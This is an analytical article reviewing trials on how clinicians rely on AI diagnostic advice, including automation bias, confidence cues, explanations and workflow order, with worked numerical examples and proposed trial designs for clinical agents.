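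The data would have to include whatever triggers the failure. A summary with an outdated drug list reads like any other, so a program given only the text would have no basis for grouping those patients together. The hospital should add facts about the record, such as whether it contains scanned letters and when someone last updated the medication list. Staff have to suspect that a fact might matter before they include it, which limits what the algorithm can discover. Similarly, the captions in the highway example mentioned cars only when they were present, so the language model left the empty road out of its first description.

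A clinician should check each description before anyone teaches it. The language model might describe a group as elderly patients with heart failure when the errors actually occur because the patients came from another hospital. Physicians who learned that description would check many charts unnecessarily and miss the same error in a younger patient from that hospital.

The recommended actions would also need to change. The experiments taught people either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it, and the researchers left collaboration between people and the AI for future work. In the spironolactone case, the best rule is to use the summary after comparing its drugs with the newest letter, so the program would have to count both the errors this check prevents and the minute it takes.

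After an update, the hospital should retest the system on the saved cases and revise the lessons if necessary. It should also test clinicians on cases they haven't seen, preferably before some of them have taken the lessons, so that it can compare those who have with those who haven't. A hospital without the staff for all this could start with one known failure, a few examples of it, and a few similar cases that the system handles correctly.

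## What trials of AI-trained clinicians show

Two randomised trials from Pakistan are the main evidence on how AI-trained physicians perform. Neither can show what the training achieved, because every physician took a course on AI before randomisation, leaving no untrained group for comparison.

### Trained physicians with and without GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial published in Nature Health, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o helped physicians diagnose written cases. The researchers trained 60 licensed physicians to use large language models, then randomly assigned them to work with conventional resources either alone or alongside GPT-4o. Each physician had 75 minutes to complete up to six cases.

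The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specified at least 10 hours of training. According to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran the trial, physicians received 20 hours, including training in how to recognise the AI's errors.

Among the 58 physicians who completed the study, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

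Access to GPT-4o greatly improved the answers of physicians who had taken this course. Training can't explain the difference, because both groups had it. Physicians may have needed the course to benefit from GPT-4o, or they might have gained just as much without it. The trial's abstract still presents the result as a sign of the "critical need for AI education", and LUMS's announcement concludes that access alone is not enough and training is essential. That may be good advice, but the trial didn't test it, because everyone who had access to GPT-4o had also taken the course.

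The score also measures more than whether a physician found the right disease. Under the registered plan, graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. A physician who named the right disease but gave little evidence would lose points. GPT-4o can write out such evidence in seconds, so part of the gain may reflect fuller answers.

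GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but LUMS reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. On average, though, the physicians lost more than they gained by departing from GPT-4o's answers or leaving parts of them out. The average scores don't show whether the physicians overruled it in the right cases.

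### Why an earlier American trial is a poor comparison

In an older trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) randomly assigned American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, and did not teach them how to write prompts. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 scored very well alone.

| | American trial | Pakistani trial |
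|---|---|---|
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
| Physicians | 50 | 58 |
| Training in the trial | None in prompting | 20 hours on AI |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain from access | 2 points | 27.5 points |

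Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points with AI, while untrained physicians in the United States gained 2. Training may not explain the difference, because the trials also differed in country, model, time allowed and year. Most of the difference comes from the physicians who worked without AI, who scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. With AI, the two groups were only about five points apart, and the untrained Americans scored higher. Physicians who start with lower scores have more to gain from a good tool.

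A better argument for crediting the training is that the Pakistani physicians gained a much larger share of the benefit available to them. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians who used it gained 2 of those points, or about an eighth. In the Pakistani trial, the corresponding gap was about 39 points, and physicians gained 27.5 of them, or about 70%.

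Training could have caused that, but so could other differences. Physicians who find cases hard may follow advice more readily. Chatbots were also newer in 2023, when 14 of the 50 Americans had used one at most once. Goh and colleagues compared the effect of GPT-4 on physicians with more and less experience of it. Those who used it more than monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4, and the rest scored half a point lower. Both estimates were too uncertain to show whether experience helped (the confidence intervals ran from −7 to 16 and from −8 to 7).

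The task also matters. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial that began a day after the diagnostic one, at the same three American institutions. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and this time those with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it.

Goh and colleagues suggested that training in prompting might help physicians use the model better, and also proposed building good prompts into the software. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial, took the second approach, giving physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them on the diagnosis. Changing the tool is a sensible way to improve results, but it doesn't show what effect training would have.

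### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

The other Pakistani trial tested what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Every physician could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to either unaltered recommendations or a set with deliberate errors in three cases. Physicians could ignore the recommendations and use other resources. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

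Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The physicians with flawed advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These physicians remained susceptible to wrong advice after their training. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced their susceptibility. The course helped if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, made no difference if they would have lost 14, and did harm if they would have lost 5. Sánchez makes the same criticism in his review. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, which doesn't require an untrained group.

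The averages also don't show how physicians did on the flawed cases alone. If physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on their three unaltered cases, and completed equal numbers of flawed and unaltered cases, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5) despite the bad advice. Some of them, though, may never have looked at the advice.

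The trial also cannot show that wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. The comparison group received good recommendations, so some of the 14-point difference may be help that the flawed-advice group missed. The researchers would have needed a third group working without AI to separate that lost help from harm.

### Whether it matters that the advice came from AI

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. On this view, a physician who got the same mistaken suggestion from a textbook or a colleague might have done just as badly.

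This is a valid criticism of the trial. All the planted errors appeared under ChatGPT's name, so the result can't separate a tendency to trust software from a tendency to believe a plausible mistake. The score also doesn't show whether physicians checked the advice. Accepting it without looking at the evidence is automation bias, but a physician who checks it carefully and is still persuaded may lack the medical knowledge to see the error.

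Researchers can test the objection by changing the label on the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians eight chest X-ray cases with accurate or inaccurate advice attributed to either an AI or a human radiologist. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that inaccurate advice influenced physicians at all levels of expertise, but that the experiment does not establish an AI-specific effect in every setting. Sánchez thinks over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain.

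Wrong AI advice is still dangerous to patients. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians performed worse in nearly all the studies that gave them incorrect AI advice. An AI system can also repeat the same mistake for every similar patient in a hospital, whereas a colleague's mistake usually affects fewer people.

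The objection matters more for deciding what to teach. If physicians follow any plausible advice, a course on language models may address the wrong problem. A general habit, such as writing down a diagnosis before hearing anyone else's, could protect them against colleagues' mistakes as well. If physicians trust software more than they trust colleagues, lessons about the software's errors make more sense. Researchers could find out by giving trained and untrained physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from software in some cases and from a colleague in others.

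### Medical students before and after using AI

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching exercise for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

After using the chatbot, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Students who had done worst at first improved the most. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time, and students with unusually low first scores would tend to do better on a second attempt anyway. The exercise can't show what the lecture contributed because all the students attended it.

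Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their answers, but they didn't seem able to tell whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a teacher-led discussion. That could help because each student would learn whether the chatbot had made her answers better or worse, but the exercise didn't test it.

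### Tests that come closer to measuring training

Mozannar and colleagues assigned the lessons at random, but their participants were not clinicians. Several studies of doctors come close to testing the effect of training, though each one's results could have another explanation.

In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiology residents in Munich received a ten-minute tutorial on using Perplexity, a search engine built on a language model. Each resident diagnosed three sets of ten brain scans, and the researchers rotated the sets among the diagnostic methods so that easier cases wouldn't favor any one method.

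| Session | Method | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conventional internet search | 32.2% |
| Second | Perplexity before the tutorial | 44.8% |
| Third | Perplexity after the tutorial | 62.5% |

Practice could explain some or all of the 17.7-point rise after the tutorial, because the tutorial always came last. By then, the residents had already diagnosed 20 difficult scans, ten of them with Perplexity. The statistical test also treated the answers as independent, although they all came from the same nine people.

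The tutorial taught residents to describe the abnormality in detail, leave out irrelevant history and use a prompt template. It raised the share of queries that gave the model a full instruction, rather than a few keywords, from 35.2% to 95.4%. It did little to teach residents how to recognise a bad answer. Hallucinations were about as common afterwards (5.7% of queries, up from 4.6%), while the share of cases in which residents felt confident or very confident rose from 31% to 54%. The study doesn't show whether residents became better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

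*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* reports a trial that did randomise a form of training. One group of doctors had five minutes of instruction in using ChatGPT, and the other had five minutes on searching the medical literature. The first group then answered the test questions with ChatGPT and the second with ordinary internet searches, so any difference between them could come from the tool, the teaching or both. Giving the comparison group a lesson of the same length was a good choice because it rules out the possibility that any short lesson would have helped.

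Other researchers have measured attitudes. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which medical residents compared AI answers to a fictional case and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't track changes in individual residents, and fewer residents completed the second survey (44) than the first (53). Even a real rise in confidence wouldn't show that residents could find more errors.

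*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation in which physicians stopped unsafe AI recommendations more often than safe ones but still let some unsafe ones through. A human colleague at the bedside persuaded a minority of the physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. The researchers suppose that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this. They didn't test such a briefing, but a proper trial could show whether it works.

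Evidence from everyday practice is rarer still. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult, a tool that reviews their decisions during a visit and shows a red rating for a serious problem. Over time, fewer of their visits started with a red rating. The researchers think the alerts taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid an alert. Those who left the most red ratings unresolved got worse again towards the end, and the researchers suspect these clinicians had lost interest.

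Lasting improvement in routine care is encouraging, but the AI in this study taught clinicians about their own mistakes. A clinician could learn to take a fuller history and still accept a wrong red rating. The asthma researchers also followed up their doctors, but only for two weeks, using a questionnaire about how well they understood and used ChatGPT. To find out whether training protects patients from AI errors, researchers would need to test whether clinicians still catch those errors months later.

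### Why rejecting more advice is not success

A test made up only of wrong AI advice can't show whether training made clinicians better at catching it or just more suspicious of all advice.

Suppose an AI system's advice is wrong 10% of the time, and training raises the share of wrong advice that clinicians reject from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of right advice they reject from 5% to 15%. If clinicians make an error whenever they accept wrong advice or reject right advice, the training increases their error rate from 10.5% to 17.5%.

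| For every 1,000 pieces of advice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 100) | 60 | 40 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 900) | 45 | 135 |
| Total errors | 105 (10.5%) | 175 (17.5%) |

With the training, the clinicians avoid 20 errors but make 90 new ones. They would make fewer errors, 100 in total, if they accepted all of the advice. The training would break even if their rejection rate for right advice rose from 5% to only about 7.2%, because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice.

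The signal detection measure *d′* describes how well people tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of how readily they reject things in general. Here, *d′* = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of right advice rejected), where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Before training, *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.39, and afterwards it is 0.25 − (−1.04), or about 1.29. These clinicians have become more suspicious without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong.

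The same training could look successful in a trial where researchers planted errors in half the cases, as they did for one group in the NEJM AI trial, because the error rate would fall from 32.5% to 27.5%. The training reduces errors only if more than a third of the advice is wrong. As models improve, a smaller share of their advice will be wrong, and general suspicion will do more harm.

The training would be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The result also depends on rejected recommendations staying rejected. A physician who doubts a correct drug list, checks it against the discharge letter and then signs the renewal loses only a minute. Teaching clinicians what to check is therefore safer than teaching them to be sceptical.

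Experiments show that people can reject too much AI advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than following bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, though about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. They rejected roughly 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. As a result, they relied on the AI appropriately in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all its advice. Explanations and more detailed advice made participants accept more but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

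An overall average can also hide harm. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that radiography students became 4.4 points more accurate after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose 13.0 points when the AI was correct and fell 9.6 points when it was incorrect. A study of training should report both figures, because a course could improve one and worsen the other. A hospital that divides work according to the four zones described earlier would need both figures for each type of case.

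### A trial that would isolate training

To measure the effect of training, researchers would randomly assign clinicians to take the course or not, then test everyone on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. In the example above, if clinicians always answer correctly after rejecting wrong advice and incorrectly after rejecting right advice, their accuracy would be as follows.

| | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
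|---|---|---|
| Trained clinicians | 85% | 60% |
| Untrained clinicians | 95% | 40% |

The NEJM AI trial covered only the top row, so it couldn't show what training had changed. With all four results, researchers can estimate the effect of training at any error rate. If *p* is the share of advice that is wrong, training changes accuracy by *p* × (60 − 40) + (1 − *p*) × (85 − 95) percentage points. Accuracy falls by 7 points at an error rate of 10% and rises by 5 points at 50%.

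Each case should have a right and a wrong version of the advice, and the researchers should randomise which version each clinician sees, because the wrong advice might otherwise fall on the hardest cases. The untrained group should have a lesson of the same length on another subject, as in the asthma trial. Cases without any advice would show whether clinicians do worse with wrong advice than alone, and whether the course improves their diagnoses even without AI.

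If half the advice in a trial is wrong, clinicians may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work, but if only a tenth is wrong, each clinician needs many cases before the researchers learn anything about how she handles errors. Twenty cases with four errors might be a reasonable compromise. The Pakistani physicians took about ten minutes per case, so the researchers would need either several sessions or shorter cases.

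Trials would also need enough clinicians to detect harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in how often clinicians reject wrong advice, each group would need to make about 95 decisions on wrong advice, which could come from 24 clinicians facing four cases each. In practice, trials would need somewhat more clinicians, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. That is feasible, since *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a prompt at the moment of decision.

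The side effect, more rejection of correct advice, is much harder to detect. In the example, training does more harm than good if the rejection rate rises from 5% to more than about 7.2%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 1,800 decisions on correct advice in each group, or more than 110 clinicians per group with 16 such cases each. A smaller trial could easily show that training helps clinicians catch errors but fail to detect that it also makes them reject more correct advice.

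The same design could compare two courses, with one group taking general AI literacy training and another studying the known failures of the system in the test. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues proposed something like the second course, using selected cases to show clinicians a system's strengths and weaknesses. They called the details an open research question. Retesting both groups a few months later would show which lessons clinicians remember.

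For an agentic system, the researchers would use completed tasks instead of single answers. They could use new charts like those in the planted-error exercise described earlier and time how long each physician took to check them.

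## Warnings and workflow at the moment of decision

A physician who took a course in March may have forgotten by October that the agent skips scanned letters. A hospital can rely less on her memory by using point-of-use cues, which are warnings, ratings or prompts that appear beside an AI output while the clinician decides. It can also change the workflow so that she forms her own opinion before she sees the system's output.

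### A traffic light beside the advice

The most direct evidence on cues comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026 by the team behind the two Pakistani trials. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw a cue. Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the answers, and the group with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

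The cue showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a percentage rating and a coloured light. The trial's registration describes how the software produced the ratings and lights.

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
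2. The software averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so it is orange. A single rating of 99% prevents a green light, so physicians may mostly see red and orange.

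The trial can't show which part of the cue helped, because physicians saw either both parts or neither. The benchmark figure may have made them more careful with every recommendation, or the lights may have helped them notice which ones were wrong. The first effect would resemble general suspicion, which can do more harm than good when most advice is right. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, including one that saw only the benchmark figure and one that saw only the ratings and lights.

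The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. If physicians completed equal numbers of cases with flawed and correct advice, that average could reflect a gain of about 15 points on the flawed cases and no change on the correct ones, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of about 5 on the correct ones. The trial does not show how much of the damage from wrong advice the cue prevented, because no group received only correct advice. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, but that trial used a different model.

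### When the rating is wrong

A rating helps only if the models that produce it can detect the error. If three models each miss 20% of errors, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time when their misses are independent, but 20% of the time when they always miss the same errors. When all three miss an error, the physician sees a wrong recommendation with a high rating, which could be worse than seeing it with no rating.

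Averaging can also hide a disagreement. If the benchmark accuracy is 85% and two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, the light turns red only when the third rates it below 65%. Displaying all three ratings would let the physician see that one was lower than the others.

The raters in the trial were not fully independent of the advice, because GPT-5.1 rated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The planted errors may have hidden this weakness, since a model can probably detect an error someone else put into its answer more easily than one of its own. The lights may therefore have worked better in the trial than they would on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

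False alarms are a separate problem, and they make up a larger share of all alarms as the advice improves. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

| For every 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a red light | 400 | 80 |
| Right, with a red light | 100 | 180 |
| Share of red lights that are false alarms | 20% | 69% |
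| Share of the other recommendations that are wrong | 20% | 2.7% |

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a physician who checks every red light finds one error for about every three checks, compared with one for every ten if she checks recommendations at random. This saves time, but more than two-thirds of the red lights are false, and she may stop checking them after a few weeks. Six cases in a single session are too few to show whether that happens.

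The rule for the red light could add to the problem. If a newer model scored 97% on the benchmark, an average rating of 95% would turn the light red. A hospital would have to adjust the threshold, and retest the ratings whenever it replaced one of the models.

A hospital with a reliable rating could also hide the advice when the rating was low. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the AI too little weight, and low-confidence advice made them perform worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure themselves. This would spare clinicians some misleading advice, but nobody would review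 the AI's high-confidence mistakes.

### Explanations as a safeguard

In a vignette study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that explaining a deliberately biased AI model's predictions did not significantly offset the harm the model did to clinicians' diagnoses. Before researchers tested ratings, many had hoped that such explanations would help clinicians spot a faulty system. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates explanations written by current language models, but it showed that a hospital could not assume an explanation would protect its patients.

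Later results are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right in 79.9% of cases with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when the system also gave its reasons (both figures give equal weight to cancers and harmless moles). With the reasons added, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the parts of the image behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could easily be due to chance.

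The form of an AI system's explanation may affect how clinicians rely on it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study in which radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists every day.

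Explanations are limited as warnings because they normally come from the same system as the answer and give reasons to accept it. The agent in the spironolactone case could explain that it had renewed the drug because the medication list included it. That would be true, but the physician would learn of the danger only if she realised the list might be out of date.

### Judging before seeing the advice

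A clinician who has already written down her own diagnosis can compare it with the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of diagnosing first in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians either to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. Each physician diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Physicians who saw the suggestion first then reconsidered their answers with it hidden, so that everyone made two decisions.

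Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. But Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" physicians, whose final answers were right only on photographs the AI got right. Among physicians who saw explanations written by a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article on the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors.

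The finding is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The study divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points corresponds to three or four people. The label "deferential" is also a rough measure. Without AI, physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. If that rate applied to the two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, about 70% to 80% of physicians would have missed all of them even without the AI's influence. Wrong suggestions barely lowered physicians' accuracy, but this is weak evidence of resistance because their accuracy was already low.

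In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, using a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The others answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised. The system also produced a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised both.

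| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before using AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, explains that the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them. Some of their seven-point gain may therefore come from looking at the case twice.

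These results seem to favour showing the AI's advice first, whereas Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. The AI's accuracy probably explains much of this conflict. In both studies it was more accurate than the physicians, so those who deferred to it did better on many cases and worse on only a few. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial measured how well each order let physicians use mostly good advice. It doesn't show which order would protect them on cases where the AI is less accurate than they are, like the unusual cases in the worked example.

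Judging first also has a drawback when the AI receives the physician's judgment. The copying effect that Bihorac described comes from this trial, where the AI's list matched the physician's much more often after the AI had received hers. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but this didn't keep the two analyses independent. A safer design would store her answer and send the model only the case. The software could then compare the two lists.

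She also needs time to write an answer. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, those who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case. For 20 patients, that adds about half an hour to the day. A hospital might therefore ask for a first judgment only on decisions where the AI's errors could do serious harm.

The clinician also has to compare her own judgment with the AI's output. Her first judgment is of little use if she replaces it with the AI's answer without asking why the two differ. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either delegated the work to the other.

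### Advice that appears during the visit

Some products show suggestions while the patient is still talking, so there is no clear point at which the physician has judged the case alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such a product with 13 Spanish family physicians, who each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected subset of the consultations, the product listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

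Physicians gave up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the 98 consultations where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched that suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it, compared with 38.8% when the assistant ran in the background and they saw nothing.

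The second figure shows that physicians often made the same mistake as the assistant without its help. Overreliance could explain only the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The true effect could be close to zero or very large. The direction fits the other evidence that physicians tend to follow wrong advice, which gives hospitals a reason to look for overreliance in their own tests.

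The assistant and the physician may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so if the physician never asked about recent travel, both would lack that information. The assistant's suggested questions could fill this gap, or they could lead her to ask only about the illness it already rated most likely.

The benefit was concentrated in hard cases. Accuracy with the assistant was about 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of cases and about 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as exploratory. They ranked the cases by how physicians had done without the assistant, so a case on which those physicians were unlucky would count as hard and then seem to benefit from the assistant. If the pattern is real, a hospital could show suggestions only on request, to avoid distracting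 physicians from diagnoses they would have got right. The company that makes the assistant supplied it and is among the authors' affiliations, so an independent trial would be valuable.

### When a cue can replace training

A cue can replace a lesson when the software can detect the trigger and the clinician can carry out the check without knowing why the system fails. In the spironolactone case, the record system can detect that a scanned letter is newer than the medication list. It could display, "This summary omits a scanned letter dated 2 October. Compare the drugs in the letter with the list below." A physician new to the hospital could follow this instruction as well as one who had taken a course.

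In the invented hospital test, more than a third of the summaries with such a letter contained an error. Physicians who checked would therefore often find one, which might keep them from ignoring the warning. The hospital would have to remove the warning if an update let the agent read scans.

However, a warning can cover only a failure that someone has already discovered. The traffic light doesn't have this limitation, because the models can rate any recommendation, but it gives the physician much less guidance. A red light doesn't show whether the diagnosis, the dose or the next test is wrong, so she has to work that out from her medical knowledge and her understanding of how such systems fail.

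She also needs to know what a rating means. A rating of 80% in the nudge trial was the average confidence of three language models. It did not mean that 80% of recommendations with that rating had proved correct. A hospital could measure how often rated recommendations are correct by checking a few hundred of them, then explain the result in a short lesson.

Training matters again when no warning appears. Physicians may take the absence of a warning as evidence that the advice is safe, as the British breast-screening readers may have done with unmarked images. Clinicians therefore need to know which failures the warnings cover. They need different knowledge when they use a public chatbot, because their hospital doesn't control it and can't add warnings to it.

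Medical expertise also affects how people use cues. Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred to the AI more than primary care physicians did, and that deferential physicians had been less accurate before seeing its suggestions. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's warning that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. A hospital that tests a cue only on senior physicians may overestimate how much it will help residents.

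The nudge trial doesn't show whether cues work without training, because every physician in it had completed at least 10 hours of instruction on language models. They may have needed the course to know how to respond to a red light, or the light may have been enough on its own. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning physicians to training, the cue, both or neither. If the cue alone did nearly as well as the two together, hospitals could save many hours of teaching.

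### Whether the findings extend to agents

These trials all tested advice on a diagnosis, not an agent that searches a record, chooses tools and queues orders, so applying their results to agents requires several assumptions.

Using AI models to rate summaries assumes that they can detect the mistakes. Suppose three models from different companies rate the summary in the spironolactone case. If they receive only the summary and the medication list, all three will probably rate it highly, because the two agree. Ratings from different models are not independent if every model relies on the same incomplete information. At least one model would need access to the scanned letter, and a program that checked for unread letters might be cheaper and more reliable.

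Another assumption is that a manageable number of warnings will be enough. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task in PhysicianBench. If software rated each call and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones, about 88% of flawless tasks would produce at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴²). A single rating at the end would avoid this, but the physician would not know which step to examine. A compromise would be to warn only about steps that can change care, such as the choice of creatinine result in the rivaroxaban case.

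Timing also matters more with an agent. A red light beside a diagnosis appears before anyone acts on the diagnosis, but an agent may have already messaged the patient by the time a warning appears in its final report. For actions that are hard to undo, the software would have to stop and show the warning before the agent proceeds.

Judging first is the hardest practice to transfer. A physician can write down three diagnoses in a minute or two, but reviewing the whole chart, the work she gave to the agent, would take her twenty minutes. She could instead make a smaller judgment before opening the summary of a patient who has just left hospital, by noting which drugs she expects the other team to have changed. For a woman treated for heart failure, spironolactone would be an obvious candidate, and seeing it renewed unchanged would give the physician a reason to open the letter. Researchers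 could test this in the trial of completed agent tasks described earlier by asking one group of physicians to make such a prediction first.
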